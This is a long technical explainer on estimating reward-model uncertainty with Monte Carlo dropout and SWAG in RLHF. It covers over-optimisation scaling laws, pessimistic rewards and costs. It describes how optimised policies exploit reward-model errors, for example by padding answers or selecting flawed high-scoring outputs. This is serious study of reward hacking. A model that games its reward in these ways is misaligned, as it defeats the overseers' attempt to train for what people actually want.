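# Monte Carlo dropout and sampled weights as uncertainty estimates for reward models

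## Reward models, policy optimisation and the error that needs estimating

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and gives a single score predicting how much people would like the answer. Developers train it on human comparisons between pairs of answers. They then train a language model to write answers that score highly, using the reward model in place of paid annotators because it can rate millions of answers. The score is an estimate from limited data, and on some answers it is badly wrong.

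One way to look for errors in a reward model is to score the same answer several times, each time with random units switched off (Monte Carlo dropout) or with slightly different weights (as in a method called SWAG), and to treat a wide spread of scores as a warning that the reward may be wrong. This requires only one network and little compute. To be useful, the warning would have to be reliable on the answers that a language model produces after training against the score, which can look quite different from the answers that the annotators compared.

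### From comparisons to a score

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The probability that an annotator prefers y to another answer y′ is then

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

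Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over the dataset, where y⁺ is the answer the annotator chose and y⁻ is the one they rejected. The network is usually a pretrained language model with one extra layer that converts the model's last internal representation of the text into a number.

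This loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves it unchanged, so two training runs can produce scores that differ by a constant but rank every pair of responses the same way. Such offsets inflate the standard deviation across runs, which makes it a misleading measure of uncertainty. To counter this, *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, adds a term to the training loss of its ensembles that pulls scores towards zero.

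### Optimising a policy against the score

The language model that produces the answers is the policy, π. The usual way to train it is reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model π_ref:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the policy and the starting model assign the same probabilities to answers, and it grows as the policy concentrates on answers that the starting model rarely gave. The KL coefficient β sets how strongly training penalises this divergence. Developers mostly train the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that changes it in many small steps.

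*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) restates the known exact solution to this objective, in which the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). Any error in the reward therefore appears in the exponent. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely under π_ref, but the reward model overrates one of them by one unit. The optimal policy gives the overrated answer 2.7 times as often as the other when β = 1, and about 22,000 times as often when β = 0.1.

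Best-of-n selection doesn't train the policy. It draws n answers from the starting model, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one. Researchers long calculated its KL divergence from the starting model as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms) for n = 1,000. Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, the model has two equally likely answers, so the true divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when each answer is so improbable that n draws rarely contain a duplicate. This is probably true of most long free-form text, but for short answers, best-of-n plots that use the formula overstate how far the policy has moved.

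### Over-optimisation

Raising a reward model's score too far eventually makes the answers worse. Researchers had seen this many times before anyone measured it carefully, because measuring it with human judges takes a very large number of labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this problem by replacing the human annotators with a model. A reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the gold reward, the fixed standard of truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. They held back a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

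They then optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n and by PPO with the KL penalty set to zero, and scored the resulting answers with both the proxy and the gold model. The plots have √KL on the horizontal axis. The proxy's curve keeps climbing. The gold curve climbs with it for a while, flattens, and turns down. With d = √KL, and with a and b as constants fitted to each reward model, the gold reward follows

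d(a − b·d) for best-of-n, and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

In the best-of-n form, gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this form from data up to n = 1,000 and then checked it on a run up to n = 60,000, so it was a real prediction for the far end of the curve. Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons both made the decline less steep. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

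In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL but brought no measurable gain in gold reward, so its effect resembled stopping early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to hyperparameters. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the design with open models and with 25% of the labels flipped. With a single reward model, they needed β = 0.2 to prevent the decline, which significantly reduced the final gold reward. These results are not very surprising, because the penalty grows with distance from the starting model whether or not the reward is accurate there. A penalty based on the reward's estimated error could in principle be more selective.

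Later work supports this pattern. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold reward. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the amount of preference data limits optimisation, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the peak gold reward over best-of-n runs up to n = 8,192. This peak grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, though plain log M fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. Their theory gives an upper bound of the same √(log M) form and implies that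 the KL budget should grow only as log M.

This growth is slow, since a five-hundredfold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by about 40%. Buying more labels of the same kind is therefore an expensive way to push the peak outwards, which makes it attractive to find out where the existing reward is reliable. Both gold-model studies measured the reward's error itself, and they are direct evidence that it grows under optimisation. They attached no uncertainty estimate to it, so they don't show whether dropout or sampled weights would detect the error.

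### Two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose a hundred annotators compare two summaries of the same article, and fifty prefer each. A reward model that gives the summaries equal scores predicts a probability of 0.5, which is right, and another thousand annotators would only confirm it. The annotators' disagreement is aleatoric uncertainty, or noise in the labels, and the Bradley-Terry probability already represents it.

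Suppose the training data contain answers of up to 300 words, the longer ones tended to be better, and the policy has drifted to writing answers of 3,000 words. The reward model may give such an answer a very high score based on a trend that nobody has checked at that length. A few hundred comparisons between very long answers would show whether the trend holds. This uncertainty is epistemic because it comes from missing data, and more data of the right kind would remove it.

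A penalty on uncertain answers should apply to the 3,000-word answer but not to the two summaries. Penalising both would push the policy away from subjects on which people disagree. Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty are harder to separate than their definitions suggest, because labels in this field are very noisy. Coste and colleagues cite annotator agreement rates of 60 to 75%. With a fixed number of comparisons, noisier labels also leave the network's weights less certain, so aleatoric noise increases epistemic uncertainty. Some proposals measure the two separately. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), for example, uses disagreement between several value networks to measure epistemic uncertainty and disagreement between annotators to measure aleatoric uncertainty.

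Another error, the gap between labels and intent, falls under neither heading. If annotators consistently choose answers that only look correct, the labels are consistent and plentiful, and the reward model can fit them with full confidence. Gao and colleagues name this gap as the main omission in their gold-model design. Injecting noise into the network will not reveal the error, because the network has learned its data well.

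### The pessimistic reward and its condition

The standard remedy is to optimise the pessimistic reward r − λu, where r is the score, u is the uncertainty estimate and λ is the weight of the penalty. Papers differ in their choice of u. RewardUQ builds its bounds from a standard deviation, whereas Coste and colleagues subtract a variance. Variance has squared units, so a λ from one paper does not carry over to the other.

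When does this help? Write r* for the true reward, and suppose that the error |r − r*| is never larger than λu. Let π̂ be the policy that maximises the average of r − λu, and let π be any other policy. Then, on average over each policy's answers (and leaving the KL term aside),

true reward of π̂ ≥ pessimistic reward of π̂ ≥ pessimistic reward of π ≥ true reward of π − 2λ · (average u on π's answers).

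The first inequality holds because r − λu never exceeds r*, and the second because π̂ is the maximiser. The third holds because r is at most λu below r*, and the penalty subtracts another λu. So π̂ can fall short of any other policy by at most twice that policy's average λu. If there is a good policy whose answers have low uncertainty, maximising the pessimistic reward gives a policy nearly as good.

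The whole argument depends on the opening inequality, whose bound has to hold on the answers that π̂ produces. Nobody knows in advance which answers those are, so mathematical treatments require the bound to hold everywhere. Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, formally introduced the "uncertainty quantifier" for learning from a fixed dataset. *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) states the condition explicitly, requiring that, with high probability, the absolute error is at most U at every state and every action. Its bound on the loss has the same factor of two. For preference data, *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) subtracts a term large enough that the penalised reward never exceeds the true one. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning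 under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, take a similar approach to best-of-n and choose the answer with the highest lower confidence bound.

These works derive u from statistical theory, using assumptions that fit large networks poorly. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, prove a bound for neural reward models, but the proof assumes an infinitely wide network, and the bound includes an additive constant that they then drop. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting* lists the link between error and uncertainty as an assumption. For a spread obtained from dropout or sampled weights, the inequality is a hypothesis that needs testing.

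### Underestimation

The natural test is the ratio of the actual error to u, measured on the policy's answers and tracked as KL grows. Underestimation is the case where this ratio becomes large. Computing it requires a gold reward, and it requires putting both rewards on a common footing first, since each has an arbitrary zero. (Gao and colleagues shift every reward model so that the starting policy's average is 0.)

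An invented example shows why the trend in the ratio of error to u matters more than its level. Suppose the average error and the average u are both 0.2 at a KL of 1 nat. The ratio is 1, and λ = 1 is enough. At 9 nats the error has grown to 2.0 but u has only doubled to 0.4, so the ratio is 5, and with λ = 1 the pessimistic reward is still too high by 1.6. Setting λ = 5 would close that gap, but it would also take a full point off ordinary answers whose error is 0.2. A larger λ would fully correct a u that was too small by the same factor everywhere, but no single λ works if the ratio rises as optimisation increases the KL.

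The uncertainty estimate u also has to rise where the reward model's error rises. If u is the same for every answer, subtracting it from the rewards does not change the ranking of the answers, so it does not change the outcome of best-of-n or reinforcement learning.

Good calibration on a fixed test set, meaning that stated probabilities match observed frequencies there, does not guarantee good calibration on answers that a policy has been optimised to score highly, because the test answers were not chosen for their scores. Gao and colleagues work out the simplest case, in which the proxy reward equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise, in proportion to the variances, so with equal variances only half of the apparent gain is real. The true reward still keeps rising in this case. In their experiments,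 however, the gold reward, which stands in for the true reward, eventually falls, so independent noise cannot be the only cause. They mainly blame the drift of the policy's answers out of the reward model's training distribution, where the relation between proxy and gold weakens.

Most research on uncertainty under changed conditions studies shifts that arise by chance, such as fog in photographs, where inputs are not selected because the model gets them wrong. An optimiser selects answers because r is high, and r can be high through quality or through error. Suppose one answer in a thousand exploits a flaw and gets an enormous score. In a test set with one answer per prompt, the flaw barely changes the average. Among 8,192 answers drawn for a single prompt, at least one such answer appears with a probability above 99.9%, and best-of-n selects it. With the pessimistic reward, best-of-n maximises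 r − λu instead, so the flaws that get through are those where r is too high and u is too low. Evidence from chance shifts is therefore indirect evidence about reward models under optimisation, and is probably too optimistic.

### The cost of an ensemble

The best-known way to obtain u is to train several reward models separately (an ensemble) and measure how much they disagree. Zhang and colleagues point out that this is awkward for large models, because during reinforcement learning all the members have to be held in memory and each has to score every sample. At two bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter reward model takes up 140 gigabytes, and five of them take up 700. The same memory could hold one larger reward model, which would itself reduce over-optimisation. Training only small add-on weights for each member (low-rank adapters, or LoRA) saves memory, but every member still has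 to be trained and has to score every sample.

Coste and colleagues call an ensemble "relatively inexpensive" because it only requires fine-tuning several copies of a pretrained model, and pretraining accounts for most of the cost. That is fair for their own reward models, which had at most 1.3 billion parameters.

Dropout and sampled weights avoid most of the extra training, and dropout also avoids storing extra copies of the network. However, each additional sample requires running at least part of the network again. RewardUQ tested its least computationally demanding methods on models of up to 32 billion parameters, but stopped at 4 billion for LoRA ensembles and dropout because of the computation they needed.

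## How dropout and weight sampling produce an uncertainty estimate

Dropout began as a remedy for overfitting. At each training step it sets each unit in a layer to zero with probability p, which keeps the network from relying on any single unit. It multiplies the surviving units by 1/(1 − p), so the layer's average output stays the same. Developers normally switch dropout off when training ends, so a reward model gives the same text the same score every time. In 2016 Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving it on and treating the variation between runs as uncertainty. They argued that the runs approximate draws from a Bayesian posterior over the weights. Weight sampling has the same aim, but it keeps every unit and uses different weights in each run.

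### Monte Carlo dropout

For a reward model, the procedure goes as follows.

1. Train the reward model on comparisons as usual, with dropout at rate p in the chosen layers.
2. When scoring, keep dropout on in those layers. (Common software turns it off for the whole network in evaluation mode, so the user has to turn it back on.)
3. Draw S random masks. Each mask is a list of zeros and ones, with a zero for every unit to drop.
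4. Score the answer once under each mask, which gives r₁, …, r_S.
5. Report the mean r̄ as the reward and the standard deviation u = √(Σ(r_s − r̄)² / (S − 1)) as the uncertainty.

*RewardUQ* uses 20 masks. *Gaussian Stochastic Weight Averaging for Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Onal, Flöge and colleagues, 2024) uses 15 in its tests of dropout and weight sampling on multiple-choice questions. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a standard deviation estimated from S samples has a typical relative error of 1/√(2(S − 1)), which is 16% for 20 masks, 19% for 15 and 35% for 5. More masks give a more precise estimate of the spread that dropout produces, but that spread may still be far from the reward model's actual error.

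With fresh masks for each answer, some answers will get a low u by luck, and best-of-n on the pessimistic reward will be more likely to select them. Reusing one set of S masks for every answer makes u a fixed function of the text.

### Where to put the dropout

A reward model's backbone is a pretrained language model that turns the text into an embedding z, a list of a few thousand numbers. A small head then converts z into a score. If dropout acts only on z, the backbone runs once and the head runs S times, so the extra samples take almost no additional computation.

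With a linear head there is no need to sample at all. Let w be the head's weights. Under a random mask the score has

mean Σ wᵢzᵢ and variance (p / (1 − p)) · Σ wᵢ²zᵢ².

The mean is exactly the score with dropout switched off, and one can calculate the variance directly. With w and z held fixed, raising p from 0.01 to 0.1 multiplies u by 3.3 for every answer. This common factor does little harm, since adjusting the penalty weight λ can offset it. RewardUQ tried dropout rates of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and selected 0.05 or 0.1 for each of its models.

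Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, say that ensembles and repeated stochastic passes both take too much computation for reinforcement learning on large language models. This objection is fair for dropout throughout the network, but not for dropout only in the head. Their reward models put a head with hidden layers of 256 and 64 units on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 backbone. The head has about 1.1 million weights, so twenty passes through it would add less than half a per cent to the computation needed for one pass through the backbone.

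Head dropout needs only one backbone pass per answer, but its u depends on the text only through z. Two answers with the same embedding therefore get the same u, even if one has a flaw that the backbone failed to represent. RewardUQ trains 20 separate small heads on one frozen backbone, which also needs only one backbone pass per answer. If 20 independently trained heads need so little compute, the case for imitating them with dropout masks is rather weak.

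A second option is dropout inside low-rank adapters. An adapter leaves a pretrained weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to it. With input h and scaling factor c, the layer's output under mask m is

Wh + c · BA(m ⊙ h) / (1 − p),

where ⊙ multiplies element by element. Onal and colleagues used this placement in Llama 2, with adapters of rank 8 on the attention queries, the attention values and the output layer, and p = 0.1. The mask affects only what fine-tuning has added, and the pretrained part Wh is the same in every run. Where fine-tuning has changed little, the scores can barely vary, however unfamiliar the text may be.

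Adapter dropout needs S passes through the backbone, because a change in an early layer alters the input to every later layer. If only the last few layers have adapters, the earlier layers can run only once. Merging the adapters into W, a common way to speed up a finished model, removes the dropout.

The third placement is dropout in every layer, as in networks that use it throughout training. This always requires S full passes. The weights are the same in each pass, so the copies of the answer can run as one batch, which takes more working memory but no additional storage.

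Both of these placements can use either a separate mask for each token (a word or piece of a word) or one mask shared by all tokens. Standard dropout code draws separate masks, so a 500-token answer uses 500 masks in each layer, and some of the noise averages out over the length of the text. Sharing one mask is closer to scoring the whole answer with one thinned network.

### Dropout on an implicit reward

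Some training methods produce no separate reward model, but they still define a reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy itself on the comparisons. It relies on the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective, which Beirami and colleagues restate. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. For a given reward function Z(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels whenever two answers to that prompt are compared.

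Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, added dropout to this construction. They inserted a dropout layer near the end of the language model and fine-tuned the model with dropout on. RewardUQ calls its version MCD-DPO and places the dropout immediately before the output layer, which converts the final embedding at each position into probabilities for the next token. Under mask m_s the reward is

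r_s(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x; m_s) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x),

and the mean and standard deviation over the masks give the score and its u. RewardUQ treats Z(x) as fixed across masks, and the starting model π_ref has no dropout. Both therefore vanish from the standard deviation, which leaves

u(x, y) = β · (standard deviation over masks of log π(y|x; m_s)).

So u measures how much dropout changes the log-probability of the answer under the policy. That log-probability is a sum over tokens, so longer answers tend to have a larger u. An answer four times as long has twice the u if every token has its own mask and the fluctuations are independent, and four times the u if one mask covers the whole answer and shifts every token's log-probability the same way. Penalizing u therefore partly penalizes length. This might help if the policy has learned to increase its reward by padding answers, but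 it wouldn't detect any error in the reward.

Mehta and colleagues print a formula for the standard deviation of each token's log-probability that squares the log-probabilities without first subtracting their mean. Taken literally, it would give a high uncertainty to any improbable token, even if the token's log-probability were the same under every dropout mask. This is probably a slip in the text. RewardUQ's formula subtracts the mean.

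The two works also use u for different things. Mehta and colleagues used it to choose which prompts to label. For each prompt, they compared the best answer's value under optimistic bounds with the best value under pessimistic bounds, and they labelled the prompts with the widest gap. A high u makes a prompt more likely to be chosen, and a u that is too low everywhere by the same factor has little effect, because only the ordering of the prompts matters. For a pessimistic reward, the size of u matters too, because the guarantee requires λu to be at least as large as the error. Success in choosing what to label is therefore only indirect evidence that the same u would restrain a policy.

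MCD-DPO takes more compute than dropout in a reward head but less than dropout everywhere. The backbone runs once, but the output layer, which is large because it covers the whole vocabulary, runs S times for every token. If that layer holds a tenth of the model's weights, using 20 masks takes about as much compute as 2.9 ordinary passes, plus one pass of the starting model. RewardUQ stops at 4 billion parameters for this method, probably more because of training than because of these extra passes, since DPO fine-tunes all the weights.

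### SWAG: sampling weights from one training run

A network's weights keep changing throughout training because each step uses a different small batch of data. Stochastic Weight Averaging-Gaussian (SWAG) fits a probability distribution to these changing weights. *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Maddox, Garipov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method for supervised networks, mostly image classifiers. It could also be applied to a reward model.

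1. Train the reward model to a good solution, then continue with a constant and fairly high learning rate, so that the weights wander around the solution and don't settle.
2. At regular intervals, take the current weights θᵢ and update two running averages, one of the weights and one of their squares.
3. At the same moments, compute the deviation θᵢ − θ̄ᵢ, where θ̄ᵢ is the running mean so far. Keep the K most recent deviations as the columns of a matrix D.
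4. When training ends, subtract the square of the mean from the mean of the squares, separately for each weight. This gives the variances Σ_diag around the final mean θ̄.
5. Draw new weights from

 θ = θ̄ + (1/√2) · Σ_diag^(1/2) · z₁ + (1/√(2(K − 1))) · D · z₂,

 where z₁ contains one standard normal number for every weight in the network and z₂ contains only K of them.
6. Repeat step 5 until there are S sets of weights, score the answer with each, and take the mean and standard deviation as with dropout.

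The z₁ term moves each weight independently. The z₂ term moves all the weights together along directions that training recently took, so it preserves some of the correlations between them. Each term alone estimates the full variance of the weights, so the formula scales each to contribute half. A complete table of correlations is impractical because, for 7 billion weights, it would have 49 billion billion entries.

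SWAG has to store K + 2 vectors, each as large as the network: the mean, the mean of the squares and the K deviations. With K = 20 and two bytes per number, they take up 308 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model. Maddox and colleagues point out that these vectors don't have to be on the GPU, but the sampled networks do whenever they score anything. Keeping 15 of them loaded would take 210 gigabytes, three times as much as a five-member ensemble, unless they are loaded one after another.

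Reward models also need a different schedule from image classifiers. Maddox and colleagues typically record the weights once per epoch (one pass through the training data). Reward models often train for a single epoch, as RewardUQ's do, which would leave one snapshot and no spread. The algorithm does allow a shorter interval. RewardUQ's main training set has about 62,000 comparisons in batches of 64, or roughly 970 steps, so a further epoch with a snapshot every 50 steps would yield 19. However, RewardUQ's cosine schedule lowers the learning rate towards zero, so snapshots from the end of such a run would be nearly identical, and their spread would be small even if the reward model were inaccurate.

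### SWAG on adapters, MultiSWAG and plain averaging

Onal and colleagues avoided most of the storage by applying SWAG only to low-rank adapters. Their adapters for Llama 2 contain about 4.5 million weights, so all K + 2 vectors would fit into about 0.2 gigabytes with K = 20. They set the constant learning rate to half the maximum used in fine-tuning and drew 15 sets of adapter weights. The pretrained backbone stays fixed, so this version estimates uncertainty only about the fine-tuning.

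Onal and colleagues also multiplied the sampled deviations by a scale factor, which they left at 1.0. A larger value spreads the samples further from the mean. They describe the factor as a way to trade accuracy against calibration, and it works much like p in dropout. In both methods, the size of u depends partly on a setting the user chooses.

All the samples from a single SWAG run lie close to one solution. MultiSWAG repeats the whole procedure in several independent training runs, five in the experiments of Onal and colleagues, and samples from each run's Gaussian. If every run contributes equally, the variance of the scores has two parts:

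total variance = average variance within a run + variance of the runs' mean scores.

An ordinary ensemble measures only the variance between training runs, and SWAG measures only the variance within a single run. MultiSWAG measures both, but it needs as many training runs as an ensemble, so for a reward model it extends the ensemble rather than replacing it with something that takes less compute. Onal and colleagues say MultiSWAG takes relatively little compute, but they are comparing it with more elaborate Bayesian methods.

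Plain stochastic weight averaging (SWA) keeps only the running mean θ̄, which gives one network and one score per answer. This network may well be a better reward model than any of the snapshots, but it has no spread from which to compute u. The same is true of reward models, such as WARM, that are made by averaging the weights of several separately trained models. Scoring each answer with all of those models would measure their disagreement, but the averaged model needs only one pass per answer.

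### The constant that the loss ignores

The two answers in a Bradley-Terry comparison always belong to the same prompt, so adding a different constant, c(x), to the scores for each prompt doesn't change the loss. Two sampled networks can therefore make the same prediction for every comparison and still give the same answer scores that are several points apart.

Here is an invented case with three sampled networks, which score one answer and a reference answer to the same prompt.

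| Sample | Answer | Reference answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| Standard deviation | 2.0 | 1.95 | 0.1 |

The raw scores suggest great uncertainty, but the networks agree almost perfectly that the answer is about one point better than the reference. The remedy is to score the difference

d_s(x, y) = r_s(x, y) − r_s(x, y_ref)

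under the same mask or the same sampled weights, and to take the standard deviation of d_s as u. Whatever constant sample s adds for this prompt cancels. With independent masks for the two answers nothing would cancel, and the noise from the reference would add to the noise from the answer.

The constant can change the ranking of answers to a prompt because u is a standard deviation, so the constant doesn't inflate it by the same amount for every answer. Suppose the shared constant has a standard deviation of 2, and two answers have their own standard deviations of 0.1 and 1, independent of the constant. Their raw values of u are then 2.00 and 2.24, so the second answer's penalty is only 12% larger, although that answer is ten times as uncertain as the first. A penalty on the variance, as in the ensembles of Coste and colleagues, avoids this problem when the independence holds, because the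 constant adds 4 to both variances and cancels in the comparison.

SWAG and dropout produce offsets differently. SWAG's snapshots score both answers of a training pair with the same weights, so the loss never corrects a drift in the shared constant. With dropout, the effect depends on the code. If each answer in a pair gets its own mask during training, a mask-dependent constant adds noise to the difference between the scores, and training tends to reduce it. RewardUQ's loss for MCD-DPO uses one mask for both answers, so training does not have this effect. Offsets in the implicit reward are also limited because the probabilities under each mask must sum to one, so no mask can make every possible answer more likely. A mask can still make all the plausible answers less likely at once by flattening the distribution.

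When RewardUQ turns its reward bounds into bounds on a preference, it subtracts the lower bound of one answer from the upper bound of the other. This treats the errors in the two rewards as if they could have opposite signs. In the example above, bounds two standard deviations wide would put the difference between the two rewards anywhere from −6.9 to 8.9, although the three sampled differences all lie between 0.9 and 1.1.

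RewardUQ reduces the problem by adding a term to its ensembles' training loss. For each comparison, the term squares the sum of the two scores, (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))², which is smallest when the scores are equal and opposite. The *reward config* page of EasyDeL, an open training library, lists a similar centring term with a default coefficient of 0.1. With centring, scoring needs no reference answer. But centring constrains the constant only on the training pairs, and the sampled networks may diverge again on prompts or answers unlike them. Subtracting a reference answer's score cancels the constant exactly for any prompt.

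Using a reference means that each sample must score it as well as the answer, though with fixed masks or weights one can compute the reference scores once per prompt and store them. It also changes the meaning of u, which becomes the uncertainty about how much better the answer is than the reference and is zero for the reference itself. An answer from the starting policy is a natural choice of reference, and averaging over several such answers makes the result less dependent on any one of them. Answers of different lengths can't share per-token masks, so dropout in the backbone must use the same mask for every token.

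### What current models and libraries do

Many modern language models have no dropout to switch on. GPT-2, released in 2019, has dropout at a rate of 0.1 in several places, but the configuration files published with Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 set the rate to zero. These files don't prove that the models were pretrained without dropout, but it is likely, because pretraining uses most text only once or a few times and overfitting is therefore a minor concern. For a reward model built on such a backbone without adapters, the dropout procedure produces S identical scores and a u of exactly zero.

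Reward-model libraries tend to disable dropout in models that have it. EasyDeL turns it off by default during reward-model training, to make behaviour more deterministic, and recommends this setting. TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models on preferences, also turns dropout off by default in recent versions. A reply in *RewardTrainer Problem*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, incorrectly calls the setting "required" and names a helper function for disabling dropout manually.

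Low-rank adapters are the exception. In Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the example for training a reward model with adapters sets their dropout rate to 0.1, the value that Onal and colleagues used. A function that sets every dropout rate in the model to zero will also turn off adapter dropout if it runs after the adapters are added. Anyone using adapter dropout to estimate uncertainty should therefore check the rates in the finished model rather than rely on the configuration.

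Dropout should generally stay off in the policy during reinforcement learning because it adds noise to the training updates. PPO and its relative GRPO, which compares a group of answers to the same prompt, depend on the ratio between an answer's probability under the current policy and its probability under the policy that generated it. This ratio should be exactly 1 before any update, but dropout makes it vary at random because the same weights give different probabilities under different masks. The algorithm limits how far the ratio can move from 1, so the noise uses up part of the permitted range.

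Dropout noise also inflates the KL penalty. Pan and colleagues write GRPO's penalty as γ − log γ − 1, where γ is the ratio of the starting model's probability to the policy's. This is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, so random errors in either direction increase it. Suppose dropout changes each token's log-probability by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. A policy identical to its starting model would then appear to be 0.005 nats away per token, or 2.5 nats over a 500-token answer. The usual formula gives about the same KL divergence for best-of-32 sampling.

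The reward model, normally a separate network with fixed weights, can still use dropout. The policy can run without dropout while the reward model scores the policy's answers under S dropout masks.

Adding dropout just before the linear head of a reward model trained without it does not change the average score, as the formula for the mean implies. Deeper in the network, added dropout causes errors because it preserves the average value of each unit but increases its average square by a factor of 1/(1 − p), and the normalisation layers in modern language models divide by the root of the average square. At p = 0.1 that root is about 5% too large. Such errors pass through dozens of layers that were never trained to tolerate missing units. The mean score can then drift away from the score without dropout, and the spread of the scores describes a network that dropout has damaged.

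The work described here provides no direct evidence on the question. RewardUQ, Mehta and colleagues, and Onal and colleagues all trained with dropout before sampling with it. Their models are an intermediate case, because the Llama and Qwen backbones were probably pretrained without dropout and then fine-tuned with it for a short period. Before trusting u in such a model, a developer can check on held-out comparisons whether the mean score over masks ranks responses as accurately as the ordinary score. If it is clearly less accurate, the masks have produced a worse reward model.

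### The cost of each method

The table below compares the methods with a five-member ensemble for a reward model of 7 billion parameters, at two bytes per weight. The memory figures include only the weights. They are based on K = 20 for SWAG, adapters as small as those of Onal and colleagues, and heads of the size that RewardUQ used. S is 15 to 20 in the experiments above.

Most of the sampling methods need less compute for training than the ensemble, but scoring uses up some of that saving. With S = 15, dropout in the adapters or in every layer needs three times as many backbone passes as the ensemble. The extra passes may be tolerable during reinforcement learning, because the policy generates its answers one token at a time, while each pass of the reward model processes a whole answer. They are harder to accept in best-of-n with thousands of short answers. Only the methods that vary just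 the head need few resources in every column.

| Method | Memory for weights | Training | Passes per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate reward models | 70 GB | 5 full runs | 5 |
| Five adapters on one backbone | 14 GB + 0.05 GB | 5 adapter runs | 5 |
| 20 small heads on one frozen backbone | 14 GB + 0.02 GB | 20 heads, no backbone training | 1, plus 20 through a head |
| Dropout before the head | 14 GB | 1 run | 1, plus S through the head |
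| Dropout in adapters | 14 GB + 0.01 GB | 1 adapter run | S |
| Dropout in every layer | 14 GB | 1 full run | S |
| Dropout on an implicit reward (MCD-DPO) | 28 GB (policy and starting model) | 1 full DPO run | 2, plus S through the output layer |
| SWAG on all weights | 14 GB per loaded sample, plus 308 GB off the GPU | 1 full run, plus a continuation | S, each with new weights |
| SWAG on adapters | 14 GB + 0.2 GB | 1 adapter run, plus a continuation | S |
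| MultiSWAG on adapters, five runs | 14 GB + 1 GB | 5 adapter runs, each with a continuation | S |
| Plain average of one run (SWA) | 14 GB | 1 full run, plus a continuation | 1, with no spread |

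## Theory: what the spread of the samples measures

Bayesian statistics clearly defines the uncertainty that u should estimate. A prior assigns a probability to every setting of the network's weights before training. Each comparison makes some settings more probable and others less, and the resulting distribution is the posterior. The less precisely the comparisons determine an answer's score, the more that score varies across networks drawn from the posterior. The standard deviation of these scores would be a good u, provided the prior and the model of the annotators are reasonable.

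Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a large network, so the theoretical question is how closely weights sampled with dropout or SWAG resemble draws from it. Most of the results come from small regression and classification networks, so they are indirect evidence about reward models. They identify errors that the spread cannot reflect, but they don't measure how often an optimised policy would exploit those errors.

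### Dropout training as variational inference

Gal and Ghahramani argued in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015, presented at a conference in 2016) that each dropout mask gives an approximate draw from the posterior.

1. Give every weight a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation 1/l. (Gal and Ghahramani derive this model from a deep Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, by keeping a finite number of hidden units.)
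2. Choose a family of simpler distributions to stand in for the posterior. Each member of the dropout family has a set of weight matrices M and draws a network by deleting each unit with probability p.
3. Find the member q with the smallest KL divergence from the posterior. This is variational inference, and it amounts to minimising

   −(average over q of the log-probability of the labels) + KL(q ‖ prior).

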